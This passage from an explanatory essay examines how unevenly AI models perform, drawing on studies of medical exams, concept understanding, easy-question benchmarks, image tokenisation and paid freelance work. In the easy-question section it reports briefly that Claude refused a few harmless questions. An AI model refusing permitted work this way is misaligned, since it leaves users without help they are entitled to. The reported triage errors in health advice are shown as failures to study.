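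An invented example shows that the two claims are compatible. Three models take a mathematics test and a test of telling the time from pictures of clocks. People average 40 in mathematics and 90 in clock reading, with a standard deviation of 20 on each. The numbers in brackets show how many human standard deviations each model is from the human average.

| | Mathematics | Clock reading | J, without clipping |
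| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 60 (+1.00) | 10 (−4.00) | 2.50 |
| Model B | 75 (+1.75) | 20 (−3.50) | 2.63 |
| Model C | 90 (+2.50) | 30 (−3.00) | 2.75 |

Across the three models, the correlation between mathematics and clock reading is exactly 1. A single factor explains all of the variance, and anyone who knows a model's mathematics score can work out its clock-reading score. Yet all three models are extremely jagged, because they are better than the average person at mathematics but very bad at telling the time.

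This is possible because a correlation doesn't depend on average scores, only on whether models that score above the models' average on one test also do so on the other. If every model scored 50 points lower on clock reading, the correlation would stay the same. Jaggedness depends on the human average, which the factor analysis doesn't include.

The ADeLe Team make much the same point when they criticise factor analysis. They note that if most models of a generation lack some ability, that ability won't explain any of the differences between them, so factor analysis won't find it. The method therefore misses any weakness that all models share, though that weakness may be the most important thing about their profiles. The team are right that factor analysis is a poor way to look for jaggedness, and for the same reason a strong general factor is no evidence against jaggedness.

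The example also shows that general improvement can make a model more jagged. Model C is better than Model A at both tests, but its J is higher because its lead over A is 1.5 human standard deviations in mathematics and only 1 in clock reading. J would fall if clock reading improved faster than mathematics. The correlation would be 1 in either case, so we can't use it to tell whether J is rising or falling.

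Human correlations are also easy to misread. If anything, abilities are more highly correlated among models than among people, although Karpathy contrasted the two by describing people's abilities as highly correlated. If a model is better at mathematics than other models, we have reason to expect it to be better than them at reading clocks, but not to expect it to read a clock as well as a person does. We can expect a human mathematician to read a clock that well because nearly all adults can, and the correlation adds little to that expectation.

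### ADeLe's 18 scales

The ADeLe Team instead chooses the abilities before looking at any scores. Lexin Zhou and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in April 2026. It uses 18 scales, including attention, reasoning and how unusual a task is (Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). Several others cover knowledge of particular fields.

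The method first scores every question on all 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more for very high demand. A written guide for each scale describes what a question at each level requires. For quantitative reasoning, a simple sum would score low and a proof from a mathematical olympiad would score high. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that the first version contained 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which makes nearly 290,000 scores.

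The researchers then give the questions to a model and measure how its success rate falls as the demand on each scale rises. Microsoft's *ADeLe* defines the model's ability on a scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. A model with an ability of 3.5 in some field would usually succeed at level 3 and fail at level 4, provided the questions weren't too hard for it in other ways.

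Because the levels come from the questions, a model's measured ability doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested. If every model were poor at something, every profile would show it, but factor analysis wouldn't reveal it. The scales can also explain why benchmarks disagree. The same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, and people have cited such results as evidence both that models can reason and that they can't. The scales show that the second kind of test demands much more, often including specialist knowledge.

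Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Newer models were generally better than older ones, but not on every scale. Knowledge depended heavily on a model's size and training, while reasoning models made clear gains in logic and social inference.

A good profile should predict how well a model will do on questions it hasn't yet answered. The researchers tested this with a standard measure called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

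| Model | New questions from familiar tasks | Questions from unfamiliar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The predictions are only slightly worse for unfamiliar tasks, which is impressive because past benchmark scores offer no obvious way to predict success on a particular new question. But an AUROC of 0.80 still means that, given one question a model gets right and one it gets wrong, the prediction ranks them in the wrong order one time in five. Some of the success must also come from demanding questions being harder for every model. The ADeLe Team report that a single scale predicts much less well than all 18 together, so the shape of a model's profile seems to add predictive information beyond its overall level.

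The 18 abilities come from theories of human and animal minds, and a model could have a weakness that none of them describes. The first version also contains only text, so it can't measure how well a model counts mugs in a photograph or reads the hands of a clock. These are among the tasks on which models differ most from people.

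## Medical examinations and what a pass implies

Medical examiners can test only a small part of what a doctor needs to know, so they ask a sample of questions and infer the rest. This works reasonably well for people, partly because they learn related things together. A student who can choose a treatment for heart failure, for example, has almost certainly learned to take a pulse. The inference is statistically justified because people's abilities are correlated in this way.

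People also misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, when the middle line should have seven. Every haiku this person writes will be wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. A model might go wrong in ways that no human candidate does, and examiners don't write questions to catch those errors.

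### Case specificity

Even for doctors, success on one case is a poor guide to success on the next. In the 1970s Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka watched experienced doctors and students think aloud as they dealt with simulated patients, and published the results in 1978 as *Medical Problem Solving*. Norman (2005), in *Research in clinical reasoning*, recounts that both groups worked in much the same way. Within minutes they thought of several possible diagnoses, then looked for evidence for or against each one; the difference was that the experts had better first ideas.

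The correlation between a doctor's results on two problems was typically only 0.1 to 0.3, so one result explained between 1% and 9% of the variance in the other. Elstein called this content specificity, now usually called case specificity. Many examiners kept looking for a general diagnostic skill. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition* quotes Christine McGuire, who called that skill a "chimera" in 1985.

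An examination can still be reliable if it has enough cases. Its reliability is the correlation we would expect between candidates' scores on it and their scores on another examination of the same length with different cases:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of cases and r is the average correlation between two cases. Examiners often aim for a reliability of 0.8, which takes ten cases if r is 0.3 and 36 if r is 0.1. At 15 minutes per case, the exam would last two and a half hours or nine hours, respectively. Written formats are quicker. *Script Concordance Tests* reports reliabilities above 0.75 for a one-hour test with 20 cases and 60 questions. By the same formula, a reliability of 0.75 implies a correlation of about 0.13 between cases, near the bottom of Elstein's range.

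Part of the effect may come from poor measurement. In *Case Specificity*, Kreiter and Bergus point out that clinical skill is much harder to define and measure than thumb length, and that psychologists have built theories of how doctors think on what is really measurement error. Such error lowers correlations. If half the variance in each case score is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 will look like 0.2.

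In *How specific is case specificity?*, Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) looked for the source of the error in scores from three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. If students simply know some diseases better than others, each student should do consistently well or badly on questions about the same patient. But about 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions within a case, so much of the apparent case specificity was question specificity. Some of that was probably luck. Each student answered each question only once, so the analysis can't separate a gap in knowledge from a slip or a good guess.

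General clinical ability seems to exist, but it takes many cases to detect. *Clinical competence* (Wimmers and colleagues, 2007) found low to moderate correlations between students' final scores in ten hospital disciplines, and concluded that students needed a general problem-solving ability as well as specific knowledge.

Doctors' performance thus varies more from case to case than a pass suggests, and models' performance can vary in a similar way. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied greatly between prediction tasks drawn from the same dataset, so a model that predicted one fact about a group of people well might predict another poorly. Examiners deal with this variation by asking more questions, and a model can answer thousands. But adding multiple-choice questions only gives a better estimate of performance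 on multiple-choice questions, not on the problems patients bring.

### Licensing questions and consultations

Models have been passing medical licensing examinations for years. MedQA is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from these examinations, with a pass mark of roughly 60%. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* gives scores of 91.0% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, and 86.2% for MedGemma, a much smaller model from Google.

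A licensing question gives the candidate a summary in which someone has already picked out the relevant symptoms and test results. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own complaint and such a summary the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by interviewing the patient, which is a large part of diagnosis but is left out of licensing questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the interview alone matched the final one in 66 cases.

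HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is closer to a consultation. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and a model earns points for meeting criteria that doctors wrote for each one. OpenAI reports scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. On a harder subset, the same models scored 0%, 31.6% and 46.2%. These scores are lower than the MedQA scores but aren't comparable with them, because hardly any answer meets every criterion. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored answers written by doctors. Doctors could improve the answers of 2024 models by editing them, but not those of the newer models.

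There is good evidence that models can write better answers than doctors, at least by criteria that reward thoroughness. Recent evidence on urgent cases is less favorable. A November 2026 study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. Many of the answers were accurate and safe, and GPT-5.5 did best. But all three models sometimes underestimated how urgently a patient needed care, missed warning signs and made major safety errors, especially in acute cases.

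*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a similar result for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. In more than half of the emergencies, it recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of a visit to an emergency department. When friends or relatives played down the symptoms in borderline cases, its advice often changed, mostly towards less urgent care. These are failures of the models themselves, since a doctor who passed a licensing examination would be expected to recognise most emergencies.

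### When members of the public use the model

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when patients question a model themselves. They gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked them which conditions might be relevant and what level of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants used either one of three randomly assigned models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

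| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

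People who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies that a little under half of its answers included a relevant condition.

The figures roughly separate the models' failures from failures in how people used them. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong care 44% of the time, which users could not have caused. The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

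For naming conditions, most of the loss came from the conversation. On average, the models' accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower when they talked to a participant than when they worked alone, often because the participant left something out. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with incomplete information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. At least another 34 points were lost between the model's suggestions and the participant's final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct, which is hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

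The users are only partly responsible for this. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask, and a model that doesn't ask is failing at part of a doctor's job. A list in which two out of three suggestions are wrong is little help to someone without medical training. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants gave very short ones.

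Patients may not be able to tell good advice from bad either. In a small study, *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors rated some models' answers to patients' questions clearly higher than others', while ten laypeople rated all the models about equally well.

Scores on examination questions did not predict which scenarios would go badly. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. Simulated patients were little better as predictors. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real participants. It did better than they did, presumably because it described its symptoms fully and took the advice it got.

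The study came out in February 2026, but its participants used models from 2024. Newer models know more medicine and may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would help real users or only widen the gap between what the model can do alone and what people achieve with it.

Users with medical training do benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model diagnosed correctly 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Practising doctors benefit too, but have trouble knowing when to trust the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that doctors took a model's correct advice 64% of the time when their own answer was wrong, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right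 and the model was wrong. If the advice came with a citation that seemed to support it, they accepted correct advice more often (77% instead of 34%) but resisted wrong advice much less often (35% instead of 92%).

Doctors may add little to what an AI model can do alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial from the same year in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors using conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI by itself.

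### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues turned the point about human misunderstandings into a formal argument. They describe a person's grasp of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. People use only a limited set of wrong rules, so there are small sets of questions, called keystones, that no person with a wrong rule can answer entirely correctly. If models can have wrong rules that people never have, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the villages with impressive fronts and nothing behind them.

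In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly answered that it didn't.

To measure how common this is, the researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions served as keystones, and 94.2% of them were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

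| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ in the first row because a model could get half of those questions right by guessing. The researchers doubled the error rate for that task so that 1 would mean no better than chance.

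*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this doubling inflates the results. The post wrongly halves all three rates, since the researchers had doubled only the first. Its better objection is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Students often memorise a definition without being able to use it, so a correct definition may not be a keystone even for humans.

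Case specificity supports this objection. If knowing the textbook description of a disease were enough to recognise it in a patient, doctors' results would vary much less from case to case. Norman also concluded that expertise depends heavily on practice with many examples. Some of the models' errors may also be disagreements about the right answer. The psychology examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts may reasonably differ on whether a post shows a particular bias.

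Mancoridis and colleagues reply to part of this. They tried a stricter keystone, which required a model to define a concept and classify several examples correctly, but models that met it did only modestly better on further examples. They also argue that people who understood the concepts would not make some of the mistakes they found. Both points are reasonable, but without human scores we can't tell how much of the 28% or 40% is peculiar to models.

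Another of their tests relies less on human comparison or expert labels. A model wrote either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later had to say which it was. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it disagreed with itself about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 0.03. DeepSeek's reasoning model was also more consistent than its ordinary one (0.04 compared with 0.13), though it did worse when grading its own answers to new questions. Extreme inconsistency was therefore limited to particular models, though a consistent model can still be wrong.

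### How people generalise from a model's answers

A patient who hears that a model has passed a medical examination has to guess what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* People estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had got a different question right, and could then revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks ranging from law to arithmetic.

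For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. The estimated probability that they did was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. They would probably lose confidence in a model's knowledge of chemistry if it got a simple question about colours wrong, but wouldn't gain any if it got the question right. This is a sensible way to judge a person, because nearly everyone who knows chemistry also knows their colours.

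The researchers then estimated how well these expectations would fit eight real models. GPT-4 fitted best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when wrong answers counted 99 times as much. The researchers concluded from the second result that larger models can give people false confidence. But GPT-4 scored only slightly below the best model, at 0.379 against 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that weighting, the score mostly reflects how doubtful people would be about questions the model gets wrong. People would have been a little over 60% confident in each model's wrong answers, so the more important finding is that they were poor at anticipating any model's mistakes.

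Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) identified a likely reason in *Human Learning about AI*. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems, and it got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. The problems that people found hard were no harder for the model than the rest. People asked to predict its results still expected it to do worse on those problems, though they expected difficulty to matter only about half as much for the model as for another person.

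In a further experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI, with feedback after each one. The person was better at the easy problems (78% to 66%) and the AI at the hard ones (66% to 23%). Even so, 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for both kinds when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result fits an earlier finding in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

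All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, when most people had little experience with such models. People may since have learned to expect uneven performance, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with current models.

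## Easy questions that strong models still miss

Humanity's First Exam, a Google benchmark, tests whether a model gets easy questions right every time.

### Building the exam

Kelly and colleagues drew up a list of 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, reversing a string of letters or following an arrow, from model blunders that people had shared widely on X and Reddit. They then wrote new questions for each skill and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Each question also had to be easy to explain, need no special knowledge, and make a model look absurd for failing it.

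Next they wrote four variants of each question, for example by renaming the people in it or rearranging the picture, and kept only variants that, like the original, at least one model got wrong. This produced 315 families of five questions. Four people tried the original question in each family, and the researchers discarded the 64 families in which fewer than three of them got it right. The researchers discarded another 115 after checking for ambiguity, wrong answer keys and variants that changed the task. They then dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four, or 544 questions. Of these, 316 include a picture.

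Because of this selection, the exam doesn't show how often models fail at easy questions in general. A model that gets 97% of these right would probably do better on the easy questions people ordinarily ask. But 16 of the 18 models in the study came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the questions were ones that older models had answered wrong. The results show how far new models still make the same kinds of mistakes.

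### One right answer and sixteen

Each model answered every question six times. The single-try score is the share of those answers that were right. To measure consistency, the researchers estimated the chance that four tries at a question would all be right:

chance = ways to pick 4 of the right answers / ways to pick any 4 of the 6 answers

There are 15 ways to pick four answers from six. If five of the six are right, five of those 15 picks contain no mistake, so the chance of picking four right answers is one third. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 picked answers are right, and the average over all families is the model's consistency score. A single wrong answer among the 24 that a model gives to a family lowers its consistency on that family to 33%, even though 96% of its answers are right.

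A small error rate on a single try can therefore become a large one over repeated tries. If a model is right 97% of the time and one mistake makes another no more or less likely, its chance of getting 16 answers right in a row is 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The five best models averaged about 97% on a single try, but their consistency averaged 85.8%, much higher than the 61% expected if errors were independent.

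This happens because errors cluster on particular questions. If a model always failed the same 3% of questions and never failed the others, repeating a question would not change the result. Only the four different questions would count, so the model's consistency would be about 0.97⁴, or 0.89. The best models are much closer to this extreme than to making independent errors.

| Model | Single try | Consistency | Consistency, mathematics and rule-following | Consistency, vision |
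| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by less than 7 points on a single try but by 29 points on consistency. About 4 of those points come from Claude refusing to answer a few harmless questions.

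Kelly and colleagues compare consistency with the chance that a model gets at least one of the 16 answers right, which is 98.5% or more for every model. They use the difference to measure how often a model can solve a family but doesn't do so reliably. But one right answer in 16 is a very easy standard to meet, because it can come from whichever of the four questions is easiest for the model.

Figures for single questions are more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra gets 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so nearly all of its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the two figures are 83.6% and 52.6%, so it gets 31% of questions right on some tries and wrong on others.

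A model that always misses a question may still have the skill the question tests. Failing one question in a family of four only weakly predicts failing the other three, which a model without the skill should also fail. When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a family, it was usually with just one of the four questions.

Models from different companies also tend to fail the same variant of a question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. Only 11 of the 324 answers to the other three variants were wrong. Thorndike and Woodworth found similarly fine-grained unevenness in people's guesses about area. There may be no general answer to whether a model can count, because it depends on the picture.

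### Mistakes with pictures

The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the failed answers by cause. It attributed 73% of them to visual perception, and Gemini 4 Carbon attributed 72% when given the same task. Since 58% of the questions include a picture, we would expect most errors to involve pictures even if the models did equally well on both kinds of question. But the models did worse on questions with pictures. The nine best models had consistency scores of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with pictures.

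The most common visual error was misjudging a position, direction or path, which accounted for 31% of all wrong answers. Miscounting accounted for another 23%. Over half of the counting errors were near misses, typically off by one. Models repeatedly miscounted objects that partly hide each other, such as keys bunched on a ring.

Longer reasoning helps much less with pictures than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision.

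### Tokens and patches

Strong models probably miss easy questions partly because of how text and pictures reach them. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a number. Developers usually build the list of tokens by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that most often occurs together, until the list has at least 100,000 entries.

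GPT-4's tokeniser cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives a number for each piece instead of its letters, so it can count the r's only if it has learned the spelling of each piece from other text. This is the usual explanation for why chatbots in 2024 often said that "strawberry" has two r's.

A model that reasons before answering can get around the problem by writing the word out one letter at a time, which makes each letter its own token, and then going through the letters in order. The same approach works for reversing a string or keeping track of a list, so it makes sense that extra reasoning helps so much with these tasks.

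Pictures go through an image encoder, which cuts them into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. In a well-known design that Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google published in 2020, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Some systems then compress the result. Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model from Alibaba, merges each group of four neighbouring patches into one token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels.

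On a clock face 200 pixels across, the tip of a long minute hand moves about 10 pixels a minute, so two or three different times can put the tip inside the same token. The numbers in the token can record exactly where the tip is, but only if the encoder has learned to record it. If it hasn't, the model can't recover the position by thinking for longer, because it reasons from the tokens and not the original picture.

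Experiments from 2024 suggest that models can fail at either stage. Shengbang Tong and colleagues found pairs of visibly different pictures that a widely used encoder represented almost identically, and models often gave wrong answers about them. Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested models on very simple drawings, asking whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. The models did badly even though a simple classifier could get the answers from the encoder's output, so the language model had failed to use information that the encoder kept.

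Patches make some visual tasks harder, but they don't seem to set a fixed limit on performance. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency is only 8 points lower on families with pictures than on text-only ones, compared with 46 points lower for Claude Fable 5.1. The next version, Fable 5.2, raised consistency in vision from 30.5% to 62.4%. Companies don't publish enough about their encoders for outsiders to know what changed. The exam gave models no tools, so they couldn't run code to crop a picture and enlarge the relevant part, as some can in ordinary use.

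### Clocks and trick questions

Models have been very bad at reading analog clocks, which depends on judging positions precisely. In September 2025 Alek Safar published ClockBench, a set of 180 pictures of analog clocks in many designs. People read the clocks correctly 89.1% of the time, while the best of 11 models did so 13.3% of the time. The typical human error was three minutes, compared with an hour for the best model.

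It's easy to be off by an hour if you read the hands separately. At 2:55 the hour hand is almost on the 3, so someone who ignores the minute hand when reading the hour could take the time to be 3:55. When models read a clock correctly, they could usually add to the time or convert it to another time zone, so they weren't failing at the arithmetic.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best model read analog clocks correctly about half the time. That was a large improvement in a few months, but still far below the human score. The figure predates GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the strongest current models may well do better.

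SimpleBench is entirely text, so trouble with images can't explain models' failures on it. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* describes the benchmark's more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. One question gives the number of ice cubes someone drops into a frying pan each minute while frying an egg, and asks how many whole cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. It looks like an arithmetic problem, but the answer is zero because the ice will have melted.

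On SimpleBench, nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview led the benchmark's ranking with 76.4%. The benchmark's introduction now gives 81.9% for Claude Fable and still puts people ahead, but Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% in September 2026.

Neither gap means much, because the human average is based on 225 answers (25 from each of nine people) and has a margin of error of at least 5 points either way. The best models are now about level with ordinary people on a test whose designers chose questions that people found easier.

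### Where people slip

People also make plenty of mistakes on easy questions. In Kelly and colleagues' study, participants with pen and paper and unlimited time got 80.3% of the 315 original questions right. The 90.8% for the final exam questions is higher partly because the researchers had removed any question that more than a quarter of people got wrong.

Nobody answered the same question repeatedly or tried the variants, so there is no human consistency score to compare with the models' scores, but we can roughly estimate one from the 90.8%. If people's errors were independent, their consistency would be about 21%. If each person always failed the same questions, and those questions were scattered randomly across families, it would be about 68%, which ten of the 18 models beat. People might score higher if their errors cluster within families, but the exam gives no evidence that they are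 more consistent than the best models.

Models and people differ more clearly in which questions they get wrong. Models did no better on original questions that all four people solved than on those that one person missed (89% compared with 93%). At least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 questions that all four people solved.

People and models make some of the same mistakes. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three people out of four answered with the name of a real treaty. In about 8% of their wrong answers, models accepted a false premise or gave the standard solution to a riddle whose details had changed. Psychologists have studied this kind of error since 1981, when Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered two, although they knew the ark was Noah's.

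Other human slips come from lapses of attention. In 1979 the British psychologist James Reason reported that 35 people who kept diaries for two weeks recorded 433 slips, nearly one per person per day. They could only record the slips they noticed. With a model, the user often has to notice the mistakes, and models differ in how much they help. Claude models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often the models hedge when they are right, so it isn't clear whether hedging is a useful warning.

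## Whole jobs: consultants, freelancers and researchers

A job is a set of tasks that an employer gives to one person. A management consultant reads spreadsheets, interviews staff, works out what is wrong with a business and writes a recommendation. A person trained to do the hardest of these tasks can nearly always do the rest, but a model that can do the hardest may not be able to do the others.

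In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer analysed work in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. He called his account the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In its simplest form, with steps that succeed or fail independently:

chance that the whole job is good = chance for part 1 × chance for part 2 × … × chance for part n

Suppose a model gets each of nine parts of a ten-part job right 99% of the time and the tenth right 40% of the time. It will complete about 37% of these jobs. A person who gets each part right 95% of the time is worse than the model at nine of the parts but will complete about 60% of the jobs. If the person takes over the tenth part and leaves the rest to the model, together they will complete about 87%. This only works if the person knows which part the model is bad at.

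### Consultants with GPT-4

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested whether professionals know this. The participants were 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting.

About half the consultants did 18 tasks that involved inventing a new shoe for a neglected market, such as suggesting ideas, dividing customers into groups and writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than consultants without it, and graders rated their answers about 40% higher. With GPT-4, consultants who had scored in the lower half on an earlier task improved by 43%, compared with 17% for the upper half.

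The others had to advise the head of a clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

| Consultants | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Without AI | 84.5% |
| With GPT-4 | 70% |
| With GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting | 60% |

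On average, access to GPT-4 lowered correctness by 19 percentage points. Most of the consultants with access still found the right answer, so they weren't simply copying, but some who could have solved the problem alone evidently trusted the model instead. The introduction to prompting didn't prevent this, and may have made them more confident in the model. Graders also rated the quality of the AI users' recommendations higher, even when the recommended brand was wrong, so a manager reading the reports would have had trouble spotting the bad ones.

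Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the brand problem with current models. Current models would probably solve it, though this is a guess, because it only requires combining a small table with a few pages of notes.

### Three benchmarks of paid work

Newer tests use larger pieces of work and usually leave the person out. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) compared three of them.

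| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant files | Only what is needed |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

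Longer tasks aren't always harder for models. The APEX-Agents tasks are the shortest, but the best model scored much lower on them than on GDPval. One possible reason is that a model has to find the relevant documents among duplicates and half-finished work for other clients, as a real consultant does. But the developers also revised these tasks to make them harder for models, and the scoring differs. A second model grades APEX-Agents answers against a list of facts, while human experts grade GDPval by comparing the model's work with a professional's. The 74% on GDPval includes ties.

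### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the most realistic of the three because clients paid for the work. It contains 240 projects that experienced freelancers had completed on the website Upwork, for which clients paid about $600 each on average. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments.

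A model receives the client's brief and files and submits its work once, with no chance to ask questions. Human judges then compare the result with what the freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would consider the model's version at least as good. The original study used three judges. A model's score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Mazeika and colleagues found that about 46% of the failed projects were poor in quality and about 36% were incomplete. The Washington Post (2026) describes a project in which the best AI system made a playable video game but ignored the client's request for a brewing theme.

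Scores rose slowly at first. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the index says they were still below 5% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

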